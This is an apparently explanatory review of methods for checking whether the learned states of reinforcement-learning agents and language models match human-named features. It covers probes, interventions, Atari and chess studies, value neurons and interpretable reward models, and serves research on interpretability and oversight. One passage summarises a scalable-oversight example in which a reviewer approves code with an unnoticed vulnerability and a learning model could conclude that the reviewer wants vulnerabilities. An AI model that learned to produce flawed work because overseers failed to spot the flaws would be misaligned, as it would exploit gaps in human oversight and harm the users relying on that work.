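For a reward-sufficient state, the continuations are sequences of actions and the forecasts are rewards. Two histories should produce the same forecasts for every sequence if they put the courier in the same cell with the same parcel, and different forecasts for at least one sequence if they don't. Comparing immediate rewards isn't enough, because the courier's two situations without a parcel lead to different rewards only after several actions.

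If the agent makes no forecasts, you can test how it generalises instead. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives each true state a random label of 0 or 1, trains the model further on a few labelled examples, and repeats this with many sets of labels. A model that has learned the states should give the same answer for any two inputs that share a state, and often different answers for inputs that don't. For the courier, that means labelling a few images and checking whether the answer carries over from the red wall to the blue one. The test depends only on which situations count as the same, so it doesn't matter whether the code is $d$ or five separate coordinates.

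All these tests need someone to supply the true states. A researcher who has only a list of features and some people to ask can show them pairs of observations that the encoder gives nearly the same code, and ask whether the same actions would earn the same rewards at the same times in both. A reward-sufficient state has to meet that standard. Asking people whether they would do the same thing in both is not enough, because a courier with a parcel would do the same thing in cell 1 and cell 3, even though the same actions would not earn the same rewards at the same times.

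People should also see pairs that the encoder separates, mixed in random order with the pairs it places close together, and without knowing which are which. Otherwise they will tend to find reasons why those close pairs belong together. A "no" doesn't always mean the encoder is wrong. VIBES placed rotated arm positions close together, and many people would call them different until someone explained that the same movements solve both. Asking for a reason with every "no" helps, because people often name the feature that the encoder has dropped.

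### When can one set of features translate into the other?

Two sets of features that draw the same distinctions may still be awkward to convert. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, ask when a linear conversion is good enough to learn what a person wants. They assume that a person values a course of events $\xi$ by adding up its features $\lambda(\xi)$, each multiplied by a weight in $R$. The person's ratings follow the same weights but depend on the features $\epsilon(o)$ that the person *believes* to be there after observing $o$. A model has its own versions, $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\epsilon$. The condition is that a single matrix $T$ converts both:

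$$\lambda(\xi) = T\,\hat\lambda(\xi) \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon(o) = T\,\hat\epsilon(o)$$

for every course of events and every observation. Weighting the human features by $R$ then gives the same totals as weighting the model's features by $T^\top R$. Whatever the person values, one set of weights on the model's features reproduces both the true value and the ratings, as long as the model allows those weights.

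If the courier's encoder gives each situation its own coordinate, in order of $d$, the matrix for the features is easy to write down:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{cell} \\ \text{parcel} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \hat\lambda$$

Lang and Forré's features describe whole trajectories, but a matrix that converts the model's features to the person's at every step also converts their totals over the steps. If the encoder outputs only $d$, no such matrix exists. The matrix only has to convert in this direction, so the model may have many more features than the person.

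In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer approves code without noticing that it contains a vulnerability, so the vulnerability is among the true features but not the believed ones. To interpret the approval correctly, the model has to represent both what the reviewer thinks is in the code and what is actually there, and the same matrix has to translate both. A linear probe trained on correct labels checks only the first equation, so it could score perfectly even if the model doesn't represent the reviewer's mistake. A machine that learned from the approval might then infer that the reviewer likes vulnerabilities.

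### In what order should the tests run?

The cheap tests come first, and interventions come last because they depend on the results of the others.

1. Keep the reward and the range of actions for which people made the list, and choose the output of interest (action, value or reward forecast).
2. Probe for each listed feature, and for a few variables that nobody listed. Use a linear probe and a flexible one, with whole episodes held out, and run both on the raw input, an untrained network and control labels. If a flexible probe with plenty of data can't find a feature, there is probably nothing to intervene on.
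3. Predict reward from the list, from the state and from both together, using a flexible predictor. This needs only recordings. If the state adds something, look for the missing feature before going on, but keep the original list as well, so that the final report can say what people left out.
4. Run the merge-and-split tests, then show people a mixture of merged and separated pairs. Distances are worth comparing mainly when the question is how the state is organised.
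5. Intervene on the features that the probes found. Prefer edits and swaps to deletions, include random changes of the same size, and confirm with a fresh probe that the target changed and the other features didn't. If that check fails, the agent's behaviour after the edit is no evidence either way.

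## What have the tests found in games and control tasks?

Two agents can solve the same task equally well but learn states that match different human features. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, showed this with two networks that learned to find the goal in a simulated maze. The maze copies one that neuroscientists used to study navigation in mice, and reaching the goal requires six choices, each between two paths.

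### Two networks in one maze

Both networks received pictures of the maze from above. They had the same architecture, two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and differed only in their output layers and learning algorithms. One used DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and estimates values only to make those adjustments less noisy.

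Halvagal and colleagues compared two ways of grouping the positions in the maze. The simpler one groups positions that have the same best action. The other groups positions that are *symmetric*, meaning that they play the same role in the task once the actions are renamed. In a grid of four cells with the goal at the top right, the top left and bottom right cells are symmetric, because going right from the first has the same result as going up from the second. Bisimulation keeps these two cells apart because it requires the *same* action to have the same result in both. A grouping that allows this renaming is called an MDP homomorphism, after the Markov decision process, the standard description of such a task.

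To find out which grouping each network had learned, they recorded the activations $h$ at every position, subtracted the average, and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the DQN network, symmetric positions were far more similar than the average pair, while positions with the same best action were not. In the PPO network it was the other way round.

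The two groupings overlap, so one could be mistaken for the other. Of all pairs, 2.4% are symmetric and 30% share a best action. Among the symmetric pairs, 62% share a best action, so a network that groups by symmetry will also seem to group slightly by action. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, which is far too few to explain the similarity in the PPO network.

Symmetric positions are also equally far from the goal, so they have equal value. As Halvagal and colleagues note, grouping positions by value in this maze is therefore the same as grouping them by symmetry. The DQN network may contain little more than the value it was trained to estimate. It can't have merged symmetric positions completely, because it has to give "up" the high value in one cell of the small grid and "right" the high value in the other. If a person listed "distance to the goal" and "which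 way to go next" as features, the first would match the DQN network better than the PPO network, and the second would match the PPO network better.

DQN also learns from a store of old experience, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the training objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which estimates values like DQN but learns from its current policy like PPO. They used a smaller maze and retrained DQN and PPO for comparison. SARSA grouped positions by symmetry, as DQN did. However, SARSA needed extra rewards based on the distance to the goal, which could have encouraged it to organise positions by distance.

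### Mirror images and new games

CartPole and Pong are too complicated for anyone to work out all the symmetric groups, so Halvagal and colleagues paired each situation with its mirror image (left to right in CartPole, top to bottom in Pong). In CartPole, the DQN and PPO networks both had similar activations when they chose the same action and opposed activations when they chose different actions. But mirror images had more similar activations than random pairs only in the DQN network. Shared actions can't explain this similarity, because mirror images call for opposite pushes. In Pong, the DQN network showed the mirror-image effect only slightly, and the PPO network grouped situations by action only in its last layers.

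A network that has learned a symmetry might learn a new game faster if that game has a similar symmetry. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, gave them new output layers, and switched them to another game. The table shows the mean score on the second game, first for agents that started from scratch and then for agents that had played the first game.

| First game | Second game | DQN | PPO |
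|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Breakout | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Breakout | Pong | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

Earlier training helped DQN in five of the six cases, though one gain was almost zero, and hurt PPO in five. The evidence is weak because each case had only three runs and most of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. The largest drop was also DQN's, from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues note that the mirror axis turns from vertical to horizontal between these two games. But it also turns between Breakout and Pong, where DQN improved slightly. They describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation,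 and suggest testing it by training PPO to encode the symmetry.

### Atari variables from the console's memory

A more detailed comparison requires a list of named variables. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) provides one for 22 games. An Atari 2600 stores a game's state in 128 bytes of memory, and enthusiasts had published annotated code explaining what many of the bytes mean. Anand and colleagues used this code to label 308 variables, such as the ball's position, the number of lives left and the direction Ms. Pac-Man is facing.

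"Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari" trained encoders on frames from random play, without reward, then froze them and trained a linear probe for each variable. The paper's own method, ST-DIM, learns to tell consecutive frames from unrelated ones, separately for each small patch of the image. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how often the probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

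| Kind of variable | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | Encoder that predicts pixels | ST-DIM | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's character | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
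| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects were the hardest to recover from every encoder's output. A ball covers so few pixels that a network trained to predict the whole image can leave it out with almost no increase in error, even though the ball is what a player most needs to track in Pong and Breakout. The untrained network scored surprisingly well, slightly better on average over all games than an encoder trained to compress and reconstruct the images (0.44 against 0.40). Without this baseline, a reader might credit training for features that any network with the same architecture would preserve.

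In the game Boxing, an encoder can take a shortcut because the on-screen clock alone is enough to tell which frames belong together. CPC, an older method that compares whole frames, learned the clock well (0.79) but hardly learned the horizontal positions of the player (0.19) and the opponent (0.15). ST-DIM can't rely on the clock in patches that don't contain it, and scored 0.92, 0.56 and 0.51 on the same three variables. The encoder that predicts pixels scored only 0.27 on the clock but about 0.5 on the boxers, which take up more of the screen.

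A low probe score doesn't always mean the encoder is faulty. The list contains what the programmers had to store, and 31 of the 35 variables for Breakout are in the miscellaneous category, which covers things like whether each block is still there. A reward-sufficient state can also omit the score display if the score doesn't affect what happens next. None of these encoders learned from reward, so the results show how the training task affects what a probe can read, not what a good player of the game would represent.

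When the encoder can't observe the full state of the game, training on the labels is not the upper limit that Anand and colleagues took it to be. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) reports a mean accuracy in that setting of about 66% for an improved version of ST-DIM and about 38% for training on the labels. The Atari comparison lacks a probe on the raw pixels, a check that Zhang later ran on IRIS.

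### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero never saw a human chess game, so nobody taught it the concepts that human players use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to look for those concepts at successive stages of its training. The probes could accurately predict many of them from the trained network. These concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly, which suggests that they are related to how it plays.

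This is good evidence that a network can arrive at human concepts without human examples. The evidence is much stronger for concepts that are hard to compute from the board, such as those that depend on how several pieces work together. Material balance, by contrast, is a weighted sum of the pieces, which AlphaZero receives as input. A linear probe could calculate it from the input alone, so finding it in the network shows little about what the network has learned.

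Probing for human concepts also can't find concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) later searched AlphaZero for such concepts and tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn them. The interventions by Bush and colleagues are stronger evidence of planning in Sokoban than a probe alone can give.

### What is in MuZero's state?

MuZero is trained without labels for pieces, paddles or balls. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined how its learned states are arranged and, according to He and colleagues, showed that the states MuZero predicts can drift far from those of the real game. MuZero's loss does nothing to prevent this. A probe trained on states encoded from real screens therefore may not work on the states MuZero predicts while planning.

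He and colleagues did not probe for named features, but their planning tests suggest what a probe might find. When the policy network guided the search without value estimates, planning in the learned model improved somewhat on the policy network alone in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but planning with the true rules improved on it much more. In Breakout, planning in the learned model never beat the policy network. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to compute values and policies, and only to a limited extent by serving as a simulator. If that is right, values and likely actions should be easy to read from MuZero's state, and there is less reason to expect the state to represent objects separately.

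### Recovering the designer's variables on purpose

In the methods described so far, any match with a human list of features was a by-product of training for something else, but some methods aim for the match directly. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) try to represent each variable the agent can control with a separate number in the learned state. Their opening example is a lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. A person can work out which property a switch controls by pressing it and comparing the result with what happens when nobody touches the lamp.

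Suppose action $a$ affects only variable $s_j$, and let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. If $x$ and $x'$ are the images before and after the step, then

$$\log\frac{P(x' \mid x, a)}{P(x' \mid x, a_0)} = \log\frac{P(s'_j \mid s, a)}{P(s'_j \mid s, a_0)}$$

All the other variables behave the same under both actions, so their probabilities cancel in this ratio. A classifier that learns to distinguish the two actions by their results estimates the ratio. The method builds the classifier from separate terms, one for each number in the learned state.

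In the courier world, going right from cell 3 with a parcel changes only the parcel, and going right from cell 2 changes only the cell. If the courier could also stand still, comparing each of these moves with standing still would isolate one variable and cancel out the wall's colour. The comparison would not isolate one variable for the step from cell 2 to cell 1 without a parcel, because that step changes both.

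Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues proved that, under several conditions, the method recovers the true variables, although their order may change and each may be stretched in a smooth, reversible way.

- The image must determine the true state, which has to vary continuously.
- At least one action must affect each variable in a way that differs from doing nothing.
- In the learned state, each action may affect only one number at a time.

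Researchers tested the method on small images of three tasks. In Taxi, a car picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In FourRooms, an agent walks through connected rooms, and in DoorKey, it needs a key to open a door. To score the result, the researchers paired each learned number with one true variable and measured how well a small network could predict the variable from that number. They report better results than three earlier methods on all three tasks, even though the taxi and its passenger move together, which breaks the method's conditions.

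The match is still imperfect. On DoorKey, the $R^2$ between each variable and its partner averaged 0.565, where 1 would be ideal. The best $R^2$ from any other number averaged 0.250, where 0 would be ideal. Removing the comparison with doing nothing lowered the partner average only to 0.508, a smaller change than the variation between runs. Removing the task of recognising the true next state lowered it to 0.199. Most of the match on DoorKey therefore came from the more ordinary parts of the method.

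The variables it failed to recover included the door's vertical position. The agent has to find the door to get through, but the door stays in one place throughout an episode, so no action affects its position. An earlier method that also uses the dependencies between variables partly recovered the position.

Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a looser match, in which a linear probe can read every true variable but the variables may be mixed together. They analysed an existing method for agents that practise without a reward. The agent draws a random direction $z$, called a skill, and earns more the further its learned state $\phi(o)$ moves in that direction:

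$$r = \big(\phi(o') - \phi(o)\big) \cdot z$$

Meanwhile, the encoder learns to make the skill recognisable from the movement. Reizinger and colleagues proved that if the skills cover every direction and the skill can be identified from each movement, the learned state is then a linear transformation of the true state, $\phi(o) = A s$. A policy that acts completely at random fails the second condition because it moves the same way for every skill.

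The proof also requires the true state to move by the same distance at every step, mostly in the direction of the current skill and, over all skills, equally often in every direction. This is a strong assumption for a body with legs. The paper's evidence for it is about the movements of the *learned* state, which training pushes towards this pattern anyway.

In tests on simulated animals, linear probes recovered the true state well. But in three of the four tests, the encoder received the true variables as input, so the result shows only that it kept them. In the fourth, the encoder received camera images of a four-legged robot. The probes also recovered the state well there, but did only moderately well on how it changed from one step to the next. The researchers set the length of the learned state to the true number of variables, which a user would not normally know. When they made it shorter,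 the probes did worse, but the agent still did well on new tasks.

### Positions, masses and stiffness

Robot researchers have run similar probes on world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a model to compress each image into 192 numbers and predict the next image's numbers, without using any reward. On Push-T, where a small pusher has to move a T-shaped block, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.974 with the pusher's true location, 0.986 with the block's location and 0.902 with the block's angle. A small neural network used as the probe reached at least 0.99 on all three. The angle may be harder for a linear probe partly because angles wrap around from 359 degrees to 0.

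The model also responded more strongly to changes in position than to changes in colour. Its prediction error rose sharply in all three environments tested when an object suddenly jumped to another place. When an object suddenly changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. This is close to what a person would want for a task about moving objects.

A model can learn such positions without predicting the future. In *Representation World Model*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) draw a straight line between the codes of two moments in a recording and train a network to recover the actions taken in between from neighbouring points on the line. Small neural networks could read the physical state from these codes about as well as from *LeWorldModel*'s on three tasks, but less well on Two-Room, in which an agent moves between two rooms. The new model still reached its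 goal in Two-Room 99.7% of the time, compared with a published 87% for *LeWorldModel*. The two models also plan differently, so the codes may not explain the higher success rate.

A comparison within Push-T avoids that problem. Training the new model to recover actions from the real codes as well as from the points on the line raised the probe's $R^2$ from 0.95 to 0.98, but the success rate stayed between 95% and 97%. Removing the training on the line itself cut the success rate from 96% to 39%.

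*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested quantities that, unlike positions, are not visible in every frame. In its simulation, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, in drag (how quickly they slow down) and in stiffness (how hard they push back). All the models had to predict their own future codes, and they differed only in what they received and what else they had to predict. The figures are the $R^2$ of linear probes.

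| What the model receives | What else it must predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch and finger movement | Nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch and finger movement | Touch and finger movement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Giving the model touch data as input did not make stiffness readable from its state, but training it to predict touch did, even when its only input was images. Stiffness affects the force of a collision much more than the motion that follows, so representing it does little to improve predictions unless the model has to predict force. The recordings did contain information about stiffness, since a network trained directly to estimate it from them reached 0.78. Tan and colleagues found the same dependence on the prediction target in recordings from real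 robots.

The results also depend on how far ahead the model must predict. For models that received only images, predicting 4 and 16 steps ahead as well as the next step raised the $R^2$ for the object's position from 0.05 to 0.90. When the penalty that keeps the codes spread out was weaker, the same change raised the $R^2$ from 0.85 to 0.99 for position and from 0.30 to 0.64 for velocity.

How well probes could read drag from a model did not always match how well the model predicted drag's effects. Drag was hard to read in all four models, partly because it only shows clearly while an object glides freely. Yet when the model that receives and predicts everything forecast how far a gliding object would travel, the distance fell with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. In another model, extra training targets made drag almost perfectly readable during glides, but the model wrongly forecast that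 objects with more drag would travel further.

### Which features are usually found?

Probes usually find large, visible things that change often, such as the positions of the main objects and the numbers on a display. They often miss small objects and properties that stay fixed during an episode, such as the place of a door or the drag on an object. Much of the rest depends on what the training rewards:

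| Training objective | Easier to read | Harder to read or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate action values | How far the goal is | Which situations share a best action |
| Choose good actions directly | The best action | How far the goal is |
| Predict the whole image | Large objects | Small objects, even important ones |
| Tell frames apart | Whatever distinguishes them most easily, such as a clock | Anything the shortcut makes unnecessary |
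| Isolate the effects of actions | What the agent can change | What it can only observe |
| Predict a sensor's readings | Properties that affect that sensor | Properties that affect only other sensors |

Most rows in the table are based on one or two studies, and the first two rows mainly on a single maze. In most studies, the features came from a simulator or the researchers, with chess as the main exception. Few studies changed a feature inside the network to test whether the agent used it.

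None of these objectives is reward-sufficiency, which would keep a small ball or a fixed door in the state if rewards depended on it. The VIBES results on Reacher-easy somewhat support this. Someone who wants a particular feature in the state should therefore make sure that training needs it to predict something. The results for touch show that supplying the feature as an input is not enough.

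## What have the tests found in language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This becomes a reinforcement learning problem when the finished text is scored. The state is the text so far, including the question, and the action is appending the next token. The reward can come from a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. For tasks without such a check, such as giving advice or writing jokes, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses.

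The language model has access to the full state, so the only difficulty is compressing it. Each layer of the model turns the text into a few thousand numbers per token, called the *hidden state*. Researchers have searched hidden states for the expected reward and for human-readable features that the reward depends on.

### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for the expected reward. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of an unfinished text is the probability that the model will get the answer right if it carries on. They trained a probe $V$, a small neural network, to estimate this probability from one layer's hidden state. The training reduces the sum of the squared *temporal difference errors*

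$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens. At the end of the answer the error is $r - V(s_T)$, the actual reward minus the last estimate. The final reward therefore anchors the last estimate, and each earlier estimate has to agree with the one after it.

They then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model went on to answer correctly than to one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5.

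To see how much of the hidden state the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked its inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUC did not fall significantly even when they removed 99% of the inputs. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*, where a neuron is one number in the hidden state. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they used for most of their interventions, 1% is about 36 neurons.

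One number can be enough to predict a yes-or-no reward, because nothing else in the hidden state can improve a forecast that already uses the right probability of a yes. Xu and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not proof. It doesn't establish where the number is stored, since a network could spread it across every neuron. The evidence that a few neurons are enough comes from the pruning results.

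The forecasts were only modestly accurate. Over four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the full hidden state and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for one of the four models it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neurons were also scored at whichever pruning level worked best, which gave them an advantage. The probe's predictions may partly reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

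### What happens without them

Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of them.

| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
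| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |

Each column shows the effect of removing the same number of neurons. The "next-token neurons" come from a probe with the same design as the value probe, but trained to predict the next token instead of the reward. Wanda is a standard method for finding the important parts of a network from its weights and activations. Removing the value probe's neurons (first column) does far more damage than any of the four baselines, so the probe found neurons that the model needs.

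It is harder to say whether the model needs the value neurons *because they carry value*. A model that had lost only its estimate of success would presumably still solve some easy problems, so 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown. To test for such a breakdown, Xu and colleagues removed the value neurons in layer 2 and compared the model's reasoning with its factual recall.

| Benchmark | Task | Before | After |
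|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This rules out a general breakdown, at least in layer 2. But a factual answer is usually a few words long, while a solution to a mathematics problem can take hundreds of tokens. If the deletion caused an answer-ruining mistake at one token in a thousand, a 5-token answer would avoid such mistakes 99.5% of the time and a 500-token answer only 61% of the time. A comparison with long texts that need no reasoning would show whether the deletion damages reasoning itself or causes occasional errors that add up over long outputs.

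The abstract describes these deletions as causal evidence, but in the body Xu and colleagues call them preliminary. They don't know whether a probe trained on different answers from the same model would pick the same neurons. Some of the chosen neurons may also have unusually large activations, and removing such neurons damages almost any network. To test this, they removed neurons chosen by four methods related to such outliers. The most damaging of these removals lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so outliers probably don't explain the whole effect. They have not tested models above 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication but don't give its results.

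The value neurons were in similar places in related models. At 99% pruning, the sets found in the original Qwen model and in a version trained further by reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.28 (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in either). The two sets of 36 neurons shared roughly 16, and chance would give less than one. So the later training probably did not create the value neurons, although two related models would also share any outliers.

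### Dopamine neurons

In animals, dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph to estimate the chance of success at that point. If a paragraph raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.8, its temporal difference error is about 0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden state, and again it predicted about as well from a small fraction of the neurons as from all of them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues had earlier looked for temporal difference learning in Llama 3 70B (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

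In the published examples, one such neuron, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The average results are weaker. Across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was only 0.28 for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, and 0.15 when the threshold was lowered to 0.1.

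Even a weak signal can help if it is used often. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems when the probe was used to pick the best of four candidates for each paragraph, and 66.1% when the pick was random.

Value corresponds poorly to a list of human-identified features, even when a probe predicts it accurately. A value of 0.4 could reflect a hard problem, an algebra mistake or a misread question, and telling these apart requires features that people can interpret.

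### Good reasoning or just a finished answer?

The usual tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero, which is meant to make each feature stand for one thing that a person can name.

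Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used reward to choose the training data for a sparse autoencoder. They kept 1,000 high-reward answers ("good reasoning") and 1,000 low-reward answers ("bad reasoning") from a reinforcement learning run. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for these answers and tested whether its features separate the two groups.

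Their measure is the *silhouette*. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to its own class and $b$ its average distance to the other class. The silhouette is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all examples. It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 for two that overlap completely. With all the features it was 0.005. When Nagilla and colleagues kept only the features that each separated the classes to some degree, and drew the result as a two-dimensional map, it rose to 0.79.

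The features were chosen for separating these 2,000 answers and then scored on the same answers, so the result may overstate how well they separate new ones. Even if all 16,384 features were independent random noise, adding up the 50 that differed most between the classes, with signs flipped so that they all pointed the same way, would separate the 2,000 answers with an AUC of about 0.77. On new answers, the AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. Choosing the features on one half of the data and scoring them on the other half removes this bias.

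It would not remove the second problem, which is that the two classes really do differ in ways unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Among the good answers, 99% put a final result in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and all of them closed the reasoning section, compared with 83%. The good answers were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. Nagilla and colleagues measured how far such differences go by training simple classifiers that never use the hidden states:

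| What the classifier receives | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases in the answer | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section, boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

Three facts about the form of the answer recover about 60% of the text classifier's advantage over guessing. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the answer is complete. The evidence for "mostly" is somewhat weak, because the 0.70 has an uncertainty of ±0.20 and the text classifier does just as well without the formatting. Some of the other words that differ between the classes could also reflect better reasoning. But anyone who calls a feature a "reasoning feature" now has to show that it does more than these classifiers.

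A last control used an existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text. It did not separate the classes, with a silhouette of 0.012 on all its features and 0.02 on the 50 that differed most. Nagilla and colleagues therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting this particular set. The control does not show whether the difference came from selecting answers by reward or merely from training on mathematical answers. Testing an autoencoder trained on unselected answers from the same source would settle this.

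The same doubt applies to one of the results on value neurons. The probe's AUC above 0.8 at the end of the answer may partly reflect whether the model reached a final result. This can't affect the probe at the end of the question, because there is no answer yet.

### Reward models built from features

A reward model gives each response a score $r$, and training fits the scores to people's choices through

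$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The score alone doesn't show what produced it, so several groups have tried to express it in terms of the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this into the model. Their method, SARM, stops halfway through a language model, turns the hidden state of the last token into features, and adds them up with learned weights:

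$$r = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Anyone can look up which features raised a score and which lowered it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the features after reading passages that activate them. A feature it linked to harmful advice has a negative weight. When the researchers multiplied the weight of a safety feature, the scores of safe responses to risky questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

SAFER starts from a finished reward model instead. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained an autoencoder on its hidden states and compared the total activity of each feature in preferred responses ($h^+$) and rejected ones ($h^-$):

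$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$, the average total activity of a feature, stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and SAFER kept the 32 rated 5. To test them, Shi and colleagues removed the training pairs in which these features favoured the preferred response least, and retrained the reward model.

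*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selected 128 features that are active more often in preferred responses and 128 that are active more often in rejected ones. It measured how far the hidden state points in each feature's direction, and a small network turned these measurements into a score. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue in which language models wrote most of the descriptions.

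All three compared their choice with a random one:

| Method | Measure | Chosen | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | Score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models | 73.6 | 68.4 (untrained feature layer) |
| SAFER, smaller model | Safety score after removing 4% of the pairs | 94.2 | 93.0 (random pairs) |
| SAFER, larger model | The same | 96.5 | 94.3 (random pairs) |
| SparseRM | Accuracy on general safety, adversarial questions and truthfulness | 94.4, 90.2, 93.6 | 93.0, 88.0, 90.7 (random directions) |

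The chosen features score higher than the random ones in every comparison, but only by a little. A reward model can therefore score well using features that mean nothing to a person, and a high score isn't evidence that the features are named correctly. In SparseRM, the full hidden state did about as well as the 256 chosen directions (94.7, 90.3 and 93.6), so compression had little effect on performance. The compressed version was slightly better at selecting data for further training, perhaps because it leaves out details that change from one data set to the next.

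Some of these models also use more features, or are harder to read, than the phrase "a few readable features" suggests. In the larger SARM, up to 192 of about 65,000 features can contribute to one score, and SparseRM passes its 256 numbers through a network that can combine them in complicated ways. The descriptions given to features can also be inaccurate. GPT-4o described one SARM feature as consistently about communication, privacy and ethics, but one of the three passages shown for it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

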